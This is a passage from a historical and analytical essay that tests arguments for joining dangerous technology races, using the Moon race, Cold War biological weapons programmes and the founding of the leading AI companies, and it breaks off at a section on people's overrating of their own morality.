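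The Soviet government gave no formal answer. In October Khrushchev told journalists that his country had no plans at present to send people to the Moon. Many years later his son Sergei said that Khrushchev had first refused because close cooperation would have shown the Americans how weak the Soviet missile force was. Sergei also said that by the autumn of 1963 his father was inclined to accept, but nobody else can confirm this change. If Sergei was right about the first refusal, the bluff about missiles also hindered a deal about the Moon.

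On 12 November Kennedy told NASA to work out proposals for cooperation, and ten days later an assassin killed him. Congress disliked the idea and soon barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. Johnson did not press the offer, and Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, two months after approving a Soviet landing. The proposal was never really tested. It came at a good moment, though, before the Soviet Union had committed to a landing and while Kennedy was growing tired of the cost.

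In January 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty. It forbids countries to claim the Moon or any other celestial body as territory, or to build military bases or test weapons there. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but it allows missiles to pass through space and countries to use spy satellites. Agreement was easier because the signatories gave up little that they expected to have soon. Even so, two and a half years before astronauts landed on the Moon, the treaty removed the prizes most likely to give the winner lasting power over the loser, though the winner could still plant a flag.

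### Prizes that last and prizes that fade

An advantage lasts if it lets the winner stop the loser from catching up. Owning the Moon might have done that. A lead in missiles does so only if the leader is prepared to destroy the other side's weapons, or to threaten to do so unless the other side stops building them. The United States did neither in the early 1960s, nor in the four years after 1945 when it alone had the atomic bomb. Other advantages fade because the loser copies the technology or finds a defence against it. For example, missiles in submarines and underground silos would soon have protected the United States from the surprise attack it feared in 1960, even if the Soviet lead had been real.

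The Moon race is an odd case because nobody caught up. Twelve Americans walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and no other country has landed anyone there. But the United States could not use this lead to stop the Soviet Union from doing anything. The Soviets turned to space stations, launching the first in 1971, and drew level in nuclear weapons during the same years. American interest in the Moon faded quickly, and NASA cancelled the last three planned landings.

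Defenders of Apollo can fairly reply that prestige was a real prize. Kennedy told Congress that no space project of the period would be "more impressive to mankind" (DPLA's *International Politics*). Dozens of newly independent countries were then choosing allies, and Soviet successes in space had made communism look like the more modern system. Coming first matters a great deal for prestige, because few people would have celebrated a second landing. It is much harder to establish how many governments the landing won over, and for how long, and it did not spare the United States defeat in Vietnam a few years later.

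Apollo also left the United States with skilled engineers, better computers and a stronger electronics industry. In the early 1960s its guidance computer used a large share of the integrated circuits made in the country, which helped to lower their price. These gains outlasted the prestige, but they came from doing the work, and the United States would have had most of them even if a Soviet crew had landed a month earlier. The best defence of the race is that Congress would never have funded the work without it. That may be true, but it would only show that the race was needed to raise the money, not that a Soviet landing would have done the United States lasting harm.

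## Will a rival exploit restraint? Biological weapons programmes

The third premise is that a rival will go on when the other side stops. The missile race and the race to the Moon can't test this, because neither side held back. The history of biological weapons comes closer to a test. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up the American programme without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Within about two years Soviet leaders had secretly decided to expand theirs, and it became the largest the world has seen.

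### The German programme that hardly existed

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, but countries could still make them, and several governments reserved the right to use them in retaliation. In the First World War, German agents had infected horses and mules bound for the Allied armies. British officials feared something worse in the Second World War, and in 1940 they set up a small research group at Porton Down in southern England. The United States followed with a much larger programme in 1942 and 1943.

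Both governments described their aim as retaliation. In spring 1944 Churchill asked the Americans for 500,000 anthrax bombs to use if Hitler attacked Britain with germs, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The United States built a huge factory in Indiana to supply them, but it was still preparing for production when the war ended.

Germany did very little work on biological weapons. Hitler had forbidden offensive research, and the few officials and scientists who tried to get round the ban never produced a usable weapon. Some of the German research was a reaction to a French biological warfare laboratory that German troops found in 1940. France had set up the laboratory largely because it feared Germany. On the three-way test, the Allied fear of German biological weapons was mistaken, as was the fear of a German atomic bomb.

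Japan doesn't fit this pattern. Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, began a biological weapons programme in occupied Manchuria in the 1930s, and his staff killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. Whatever he told his superiors about foreign research, the programme was not a deterrent, because the army used the weapons against Chinese towns that could not respond in kind.

The Soviet programme was older than the British and American ones, so it can't have begun as a reply to them. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces it to a secret decree of 1928. Soviet officers had seen disease cause more casualties than weapons in Russia's recent wars. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that the country was "fully prepared" to use biological weapons against an enemy who used them first. The Kremlin regretted the remark, because it wanted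 the world to think that only capitalist states had them.

The American programme continued after the German threat ended, as the Manhattan Project had. Issues in Science and Technology attributes this to bureaucratic momentum and fear of a covert attack. American intelligence officers gave Ishii immunity from prosecution in exchange for his data, and the Soviet programme also used what the Soviets had learned from the Japanese.

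### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

By 1969 the programme had become a political embarrassment. The year before, nerve gas from an army test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for an immediate review, which would be the government's first in more than 15 years.

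Laird also wanted officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" because it lumped two programmes together, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Once officials considered the two separately, the president could give up one and keep the other. After several delays, mostly at the Defense Department, the National Security Council discussed a 51-page report on 18 November.

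The military case against the weapons was that commanders couldn't rely on them. They took days to act, depended on the weather and might infect friendly troops or civilians. The United States also didn't need them for deterrence, since it could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of retaliating in kind, but struggled to describe a war in which a president would use it.

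Issues in Science and Technology notes that Nixon stopped the programme just as it had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years. Trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that an attack could cover a very large area. This success strengthened a different argument for stopping, which Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, pressed on Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The United States already had nuclear weapons and the world's most expensive armed forces. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help countries that could afford neither, and American research was showing them that it could work. A country in America's position therefore gained most if nobody had biological weapons, even if it was the best at making them.

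Meselson's argument counts against "better us than them". If a technology is cheap to copy, a responsible party that develops it first may be doing the expensive part of the work for everyone else.

On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced all biological weapons, including those meant to incapacitate rather than kill. His *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) described their consequences as "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". In February 1970 he also renounced toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and the government turned laboratories in Maryland over to cancer research.

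Nixon kept the United States' chemical weapons for retaliation and continued research into vaccines and other defences. The secret order, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), also allowed scientists to study offensive methods as far as needed to design defences, and required the CIA to keep watching other countries. A suspicious foreign government could have read the exception for offensive research as a loophole.

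Nixon told the public that renouncing biological weapons would not leave the country vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who did not show the same restraint. His decision didn't depend on Soviet good faith or on settling the third premise, because he and his advisers had in effect rejected the second, that having the weapon brings a large advantage.

### A treaty without inspectors

In 1969 Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty against them, separate from the stalled talks on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the final text. Countries that joined the Biological Weapons Convention promised not to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer such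 weapons. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975.

The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* reports that the superpowers cut a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. Losing the verification provisions mattered less than it sounds, because the British had proposed investigations after a complaint that someone had used the weapons, not routine visits to laboratories. Under the final text, a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

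American officials accepted the lack of inspections partly because they expected a country that cheated to gain little. Inspection would also have been difficult, since a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, and the Soviet government was unwilling to admit inspectors. But without inspections, the Americans could not tell whether the Soviet Union was breaking its promise, and Soviet officials who doubted that the Americans were keeping theirs had no good way to find out.

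### The secret expansion

In the late 1960s the Soviet programme was in poor shape. Zilinskas reports that, according to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the programme, the military command had considered closing it. Many senior officers thought that nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Soviet biology was also weak. For decades biologists could not openly teach or practise genetics, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected it.

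Two men did most to revive the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the West in genetic engineering and saw that the military would pay for it. He reportedly said that the party leadership would never fund ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He may never have said this, but most of the former weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought he had the most influence in persuading the leaders. His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the programme since the 1950s and was trying to save it.

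At the end of 1971, while Soviet diplomats were finalising the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug company. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology) reports five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories working under civilian cover. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Strategic Studies Quarterly), the programme involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff over its history.

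In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and for some years Meselson and other Western scientists found this explanation plausible. American officials suspected a military laboratory in the city.

The evidence that settled the question came out after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had breathed the bacteria in. In 1992 and 1993 Meselson took a team to the city, interviewed the families and mapped where the victims had been during the day on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military laboratory. Farm animals had died in villages further along the same line, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced.

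By then defectors had described the rest of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, fled to Britain in 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published Kremlin papers that show how officials reacted. When the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging a little information with the Americans, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before. The British and American ambassadors protested jointly on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent President Gorbachev a letter that left out so much that Hoffman counts it as evidence that officials lied to their own president. In August the sentence "We have no biological weapons" was still in the foreign minister's speaking notes for a meeting with his American counterpart.

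President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. That September Russia agreed to let British and American experts into its biological facilities, but it never opened the military institutes. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia went back to denying that there had ever been an offensive programme.

### Exploitation or mistaken belief

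The sequence of events looks bad for restraint:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1967 | Large programme under way | Secret decree orders preparations to match the American ones |
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons | Programme stagnating |
| End of 1971 | Destruction of stocks under way | Leaders approve a massive expansion |
| April 1972 | Signs the convention | Signs the convention |
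| January 1973 | Stocks almost gone | Leaders step up the work again |

On one reading, Soviet leaders saw an opponent disarm and took advantage. Zilinskas argues that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over. He thinks the leaders were attracted by the chance to surprise the United States with weapons it had no defence against. Brezhnev reportedly told colleagues in 1971 that they would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get Western credit and technology, while military programmes continued.

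The other reading is that the people who made the decision believed the Americans were cheating too. KGB officers told everyone who worked in the secret laboratories that the United States still had an offensive programme. When a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, their conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, and the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials were hiding weapons work in civilian institutes, so they could easily suspect that the Americans had moved theirs to universities and drug companies.

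American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. According to Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, passed on false reports that the United States had kept a clandestine programme after Nixon's announcement. Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, notes that Soviet leaders intensified their own work in January 1973, at about the time these reports were arriving.

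Leitenberg and Zilinskas accept that the deception happened and call it "a horrendous mistake", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. But they claim less for its effects than Garthoff's title might suggest. They think it may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held. They also think it may have greatly increased one part of the programme, anthrax production, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Soviet orders are still secret, so the evidence for a link is mainly the timing. The timing also counts against blaming the deception for the whole expansion, because Soviet leaders had approved the expansion more than a year before January 1973.

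The motives of Ovchinnikov and Smirnov complicate both readings. Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology, Smirnov wanted to save his directorate, and an American threat was useful to both men whether or not it existed. Soviet military intelligence regularly exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get the weapons they wanted, much as the American Air Force had gained from the missile gap. A general who heard from Smirnov that the Americans had only hidden their programme could not check. Some of the people who approved the expansion may therefore have been sincere, even though others knew better. The military also had China in mind, a concern that American restraint did not affect, and many of the former weapons scientists thought that China would have been the target.

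The Soviet expansion would probably have gone ahead even if Nixon had kept the American programme. Smirnov could have argued for it more easily, because the threat would have been real, and the decree of 1967 shows that Soviet leaders were already inclined to match the Americans. So the third premise was true in that the Soviet Union continued its programme, but there is little sign that it did so because the United States had stopped, as the word "exploited" implies.

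Nobody tried restraint with mutual inspections, which might have worked better. The only evidence of what it might have done comes from December 1991, when Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy head of Biopreparat, visited former weapons sites in the United States as part of an exchange. He came away convinced that the Americans had no offensive programme, resigned soon afterwards and moved to the United States, where he became known as Ken Alibek. But he was only one official, and the Soviet Union was falling apart. The generals who ran the military institutes kept them closed to outsiders even after Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop.

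### What the United States lost

For two decades the Soviet Union had a growing arsenal of biological weapons and the United States had none. It is hard to find any benefit the Soviet Union gained from this. It never used the weapons against the United States or threatened to. After signing the convention it could not admit to having them, so they could not serve as a deterrent. Soviet engineers never finished a missile system to deliver them to America. The only people the programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. The publisher's summary of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012) says that the research cost billions of roubles and "added nothing to the country's security".

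A defender of the American programme could reply that the United States was lucky. Soviet planners apparently meant to use disease against the survivors of a nuclear war, and the weapons might have killed a great many people. But American biological weapons would not have protected those survivors. Vaccines, medicines and early warning might have, and Nixon's decision allowed work on all three. American biological weapons would hardly have deterred the attack either, since thousands of nuclear warheads would already have failed to deter the Soviet government.

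Restraint did hurt the United States in another way, because the country stopped monitoring its rival closely. Nixon had promised that the intelligence agencies would watch for cheating, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s as meagre and often of dubious value. Better intelligence would have given the country a reason to spend more on defences, but not much reason to rebuild the weapons.

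Continuing the American programme would also have increased the risk of an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk, without stopping the Soviet programme. It might even have made the Soviet programme more dangerous. One Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design that the United States had declassified in the 1970s, so the Soviets were still benefiting from American work after the American programme had closed.

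The hope that American restraint would keep biological weapons from poorer countries is harder to judge. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 and secretly made the weapons in the 1980s, and South Africa had a smaller programme. But few governments are known to have tried to make them, although they are far cheaper than nuclear weapons. Many governments may have agreed with Nixon's advisers that biological weapons were not much use.

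The United States could be wrong about Soviet intentions for twenty years and suffer little for it because it had nuclear weapons. A country that gave up its only deterrent in exchange for the same unverified promise would have risked far more.

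## Does one more careful builder make things safer? How the AI companies were founded

The fourth premise is that our joining the race raises the chance of a good outcome more than the added haste raises the chance of a bad one. The leading AI companies are a good test because most of their founders said they were entering a dangerous field to make it safer. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' private emails public before a jury found that he had filed it too late, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

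| Company | Founded | Who "them" was | Version of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | No particular rival | None |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google, and later China | Being first, a counterweight, influence |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Less careful developers, and authoritarian states | Influence over companies, being first among states |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI and Google | A counterweight |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Companies under commercial pressure | Being first |

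OpenAI's founders wanted to balance one company, Google. Three of the people who built OpenAI later started competitors of their own.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when very few people were trying to build AGI. They had no rival to beat, so "better us than them" hardly describes their decision. In 2014 they sold the company to Google, which gave them far more money and computing power. The sale also made Google the "them" for the founders of the next company, OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons OpenAI was founded. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk told the jury a more personal story, in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly prefers his own species.

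Altman's first message to Musk was about who should build AI first. A month later, in June 2015, he proposed to build the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power, because a future in which many people shared it seemed the safest. Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that Musk wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind. Whoever builds the first general AI will for a while be the only one to have it, so building it first is compatible with spreading power only if the winner shares it.

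Sharing research carried its own risks. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving away AI research might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now, at least for recruiting. Eighteen months later he reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI research at Tesla, wrote that unless OpenAI could seriously compete with Google, its open research might be "making things worse", because Google could immediately copy any advance and use it on a larger scale (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

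### What it cost to be a counterweight

Greg Brockman, another co-founder, hoped in November 2015 that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion to humanity winning, whichever company was ahead. Less than three weeks later, on the day of the public launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had hired. The next day OpenAI raised its founding staff's salaries by $100,000 each. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding, arguing that $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending.

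In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success within two or three years was probably above 10%. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published to defend itself against him, he added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". American Air Force analysts had taken much the same approach to Soviet missiles. Overestimating a rival has little downside only if it doesn't make you hurry, and Musk wanted OpenAI to hurry. By December he worried that DeepMind was moving very fast and that a non-profit might lack urgency.

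In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. Musk left the board in February 2018, and that December he told them to raise billions a year immediately "or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay its investors a limited profit. All of this made sense for an organisation that had to keep up with Google. The counterweight version of the argument commits a founder to this kind of growth, because an organisation has to be about as powerful as the rival it is meant to balance.

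OpenAI's founders saw the danger. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018, and he said they were unwilling to destroy the world in a close race. He also hoped OpenAI's example would keep other developers honest. In its charter, published that April, OpenAI repeated this hope and argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to success.

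By then OpenAI's leaders had a second "them", China. In July 2017 Musk had sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI. He commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. He did not discuss whether OpenAI could avoid the problem by developing less that others would want to steal.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

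Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of them had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, and had shown that such models improve predictably as they grow. That finding gave every competitor a reason to build bigger ones. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deployed AI they could not trust. It named no rival company, so the "them" in its version of the argument was anyone less careful.

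In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains more fully why the company exists. He had worked on the risks of AI since 2016 and wondered whether he should be in the field at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended on how developers built the technology and how societies governed it. A company that built AI carefully could therefore make the total risk lower than it would be without that company, which is almost exactly the fourth premise.

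The "race to the top" is meant to achieve this. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can use, and its good practices help it recruit. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

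Copying changes the earlier calculation, in which our joining could only make the rival more dangerous. Suppose the rival also adopts some of our precautions, and this cuts its risk by k. Joining then lowers the total risk if

a × U1 + (1 − a) × (R1 − k) < R0

With the same invented numbers as before (R0 of 20%, R1 of 26%, U1 of 14%) and a 0.4 chance of finishing first, joining makes things worse if k is zero but helps if k is more than 2 percentage points. A company with no chance of finishing first could still do good, but k would have to be above 6 points to more than offset the risk from the haste it added.

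Amodei says that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he rejects the "be first" version between companies and accepts it between countries. He admits "a real tension" because the leading company does the most to raise the others' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. In the calculation, a company that moves to the front raises both k and R1, but k won't necessarily rise more.

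Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he thinks even the best current practice is woefully inadequate. On that view k is small, because a rival that copies an inadequate precaution is still dangerous. Mowshowitz also points out that a company in second place can still push others to improve their safety. Amodei accepts that this works to some extent, though less well. If so, Anthropic needs an argument for leading, beyond the general case for being near the front.

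How much good the company can do also depends on how hard the alignment problem is. In 2023, Anthropic described three possibilities. If AI is easy to make safe, a catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does. If the problem is unsolvable, the company's job is to prove it and raise the alarm, and any haste it has added has only done harm. Its safety research matters most if the difficulty is somewhere in between. Amodei now writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that the company would stop if it came to think otherwise.

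### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He presented the company as a third option beside OpenAI and Google. This was the counterweight version of the argument again, but OpenAI, his first counterweight, was now one of the companies to be balanced. He also thought he could build a better AI, because he believed that one that cared above all about the truth would probably look after humanity.

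Musk has not always claimed a safety motive. In July 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would want to be there to see it even if it was not (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Rotblat found that the same curiosity was the most common reason for staying at Los Alamos.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned a single product, a safe superintelligence, and said they would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They named no rival, but they were clearly criticizing companies that sell products along the way. Their reasoning comes closest to the "be first" version of the argument. A company that releases nothing until it has built superintelligence does not alarm its rivals with new products, but it still competes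 with them for researchers and money, and it has fewer chances to influence them by example.

### Musk's view of what he started

In an interview The Economist released on 23 July 2026, Musk said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had "more or less a monopoly on AI", and that Anthropic had come out of OpenAI and was now the leader. He said these actions had accelerated AI, which he had not intended. "All roads lead to acceleration of AI," he said, so he could either be sad about it or "join the club" (The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026)).

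His last remark is an unsupported claim of inevitability, and it also suited him. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* notes that his decision to look on the bright side of AI conveniently serves his interests. His claim about OpenAI deserves more weight, because he was admitting that his own plan had backfired. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that two weeks earlier he had also conceded that he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic. Still, Musk is a participant giving his opinion. By saying that he accidentally set off the AI race, he also claims a large place in history, and he did not say how much sooner anything had happened.

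In September, Musk and Altman both backed Amodei's call to slow down, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*. So the heads of three companies that joined the race partly for safety's sake agreed that it was going too fast. A founder can believe that and still think the race would be worse without his company.

### Signs that new companies hurried the others

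The best-documented case is ChatGPT's effect on Google. Google had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not released it to the general public, partly because false or offensive answers could have damaged Google's reputation. OpenAI's founders had set out to restrain Google, but the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gave Google a reason to be less cautious. Within weeks, according to press reports, Google's management had declared a "code red". In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement that contained a mistake about a space telescope, and in April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

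This evidence is about products, and it is harder to tell how much faster the underlying research went. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT runs on, in 2017, and by Karpathy's estimate DeepMind was already spending about $250 million a year in 2016. Google would have kept building larger models without OpenAI, though perhaps with less money and more time for testing. Defenders of early release add that ChatGPT's release gave the public and governments a warning about AI while the systems were still fairly weak. That is a real benefit that a company keeping its work secret until the end could not have provided.

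New companies probably speed up the field mainly by attracting money. Karpathy argued in 2018 that progress came mostly from computing power, data and infrastructure, and that the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s. If he was right, anyone who persuades investors to pay for more computers brings powerful AI closer. Musk was disturbed in October 2022 to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion, and by July 2026 he put the figure at $800 billion. The rise doesn't measure the speed of research, and much of the money might otherwise have gone to Google. But investors who had missed one successful AI company had a reason to back the next.

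The early emails suggest that AI researchers moved between companies more than their total number grew. Other companies already wanted OpenAI's first researchers. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year, and Sutskever came from Google. Each departure slowed Google slightly, which offset some of OpenAI's gain. The bidding for researchers probably had a larger effect later, when high salaries drew in students and scientists who would otherwise have worked on something else.

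Anthropic at first tried to limit its own effect on the race. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, collects accounts from people who spoke to Amodei in the company's early years. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier. The writer Gwern, who talked to Amodei in October 2022, came away thinking the company would build the best models for its research but release only second-best ones, catching up only after a competitor moved ahead. Some employees later said this had been a priority at the time but never a commitment. That restraint had ended by March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said the model advanced the frontier.

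### Signs that careful builders made the others safer

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main AI model, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude in 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. If an earlier release would have alarmed Google as ChatGPT did, holding Claude back delayed the rush by perhaps six to eight months. OpenAI had similarly waited nearly nine months in 2019 before publishing the full version of its language model GPT-2.

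The companies gave something up by delaying, which is evidence of their sincerity. The delays are weaker evidence for the fourth premise, because without Anthropic there would have been no Claude to hold back. A company that delays its own product adds less to the race, but to make the world safer than if it had never existed, it has to change what others do.

Defenders' most common example is the safety framework, a policy that requires stronger precautions as a company's models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account. But Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that the similarity between the frameworks doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the others, because all three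 companies faced the same pressure from regulators. The British government, for example, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

Some safety methods also make AI more profitable. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. The method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, spread to every major company. It made language models more polite and more willing to follow instructions, which also made ChatGPT a product people wanted to use. Anthropic acknowledges a debate about whether this "really" was safety research, and maintains that it was. The method may have lowered the risk from each system while speeding up the whole field, and nobody has worked out which effect was larger.

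The recruiting story is harder to check, because Amodei does not say which companies changed or what they did. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that a candidate who hopes to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with the decision, leading the other company to overestimate how much recruits care about it. That error would usually do good, but a competitor that learned the truth could drop the practice.

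Having several capable companies may also help because they can inspect each other's work. Musk told The Economist that Amazon, not a government official, noticed the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos model and called the White House. He wants competitors to have a week or two to test each new model before its release, since each has an incentive to expose the others' faults. But inspectors need expertise and access, which a public institute or a university could have without building a rival model.

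### Why the counterfactual is hard to establish

Whether a company made things safer depends on what its founders, investors and rivals would have done without it, which is difficult to know. Musk says that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they did not trust Altman, and that they would otherwise still be there. If they had stayed, OpenAI would have kept some of its most safety-minded staff, who might have made it more careful or might have lost every argument. They might also have quit anyway and gone to Google. The answer differs in each case, and the people best placed to judge work for these companies or compete with them.

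Computers were also becoming cheaper and more powerful in these years. In 2017, Sutskever expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for several years. Better chips, which every developer could buy, therefore caused part of what looks like the effect of a new company.

Google's internal plans from before November 2022 would show when it meant to release a chatbot and how much testing it had scheduled. Comparing those plans with Bard's actual schedule would give a rough measure of how much ChatGPT rushed Google. The best evidence for the race to the top would be internal documents in which rivals said they had changed something because of Anthropic's practice or because they had lost a recruit to Anthropic. This evidence would be stronger if the change was expensive and if companies that compete with Anthropic for staff made it sooner than companies that don't.

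The post on the Effective Altruism Forum complains that Anthropic has removed promises from its Responsible Scaling Policy, including one to plan for a pause. Another way to test Amodei's claim about his company's influence is to check whether competitors relaxed their own rules soon afterwards. If some did, that would support his claim, but it would also mean that Anthropic's influence can weaken other companies' rules. If none did, the similar frameworks of 2023 and 2024 probably owed more to regulators than to Anthropic.

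On present evidence, the fourth premise looks weaker for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI joined the race when Google had few serious competitors, and Google's response to ChatGPT is documented. Anthropic joined when several companies were already competing, so its arrival probably added less haste, and others adopted at least one practice after Anthropic did. This comparison favors Anthropic most in its early years, when it followed the leaders, because now that it leads, the others have to match its pace.

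The founders also overlooked the companies that might grow out of their own. Altman and Musk were deciding whether to add one careful laboratory to a field that Google dominated. OpenAI was followed by Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, whose founders had learned the business or made their names in AI at OpenAI. Anyone who starts a company to balance a rival should also count the companies its staff will go on to start, because each may speed up the race again for the same reason.

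## Who decides that we are the better side?

The fifth premise is that we would handle the technology better than the rival, and would keep doing so. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all believed something like this about themselves, though only one of these companies can be the safest. The premise combines a judgement about how careful each party is today with a forecast of how careful it will be when the technology is finished, possibly years from now.

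### How people rate their own morality

Most people think they are better than average, and they exaggerate most about their morals. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2017) asked 270 people how well traits related to morality, competence or friendliness described them and the average person. Rating oneself higher can be reasonable, because people know more about their own good deeds than about those of strangers, so Tappin and McKay estimated how much of the gap between the two ratings this could justify. Almost everyone still overrated their own morality, and by more than they overrated their other qualities.

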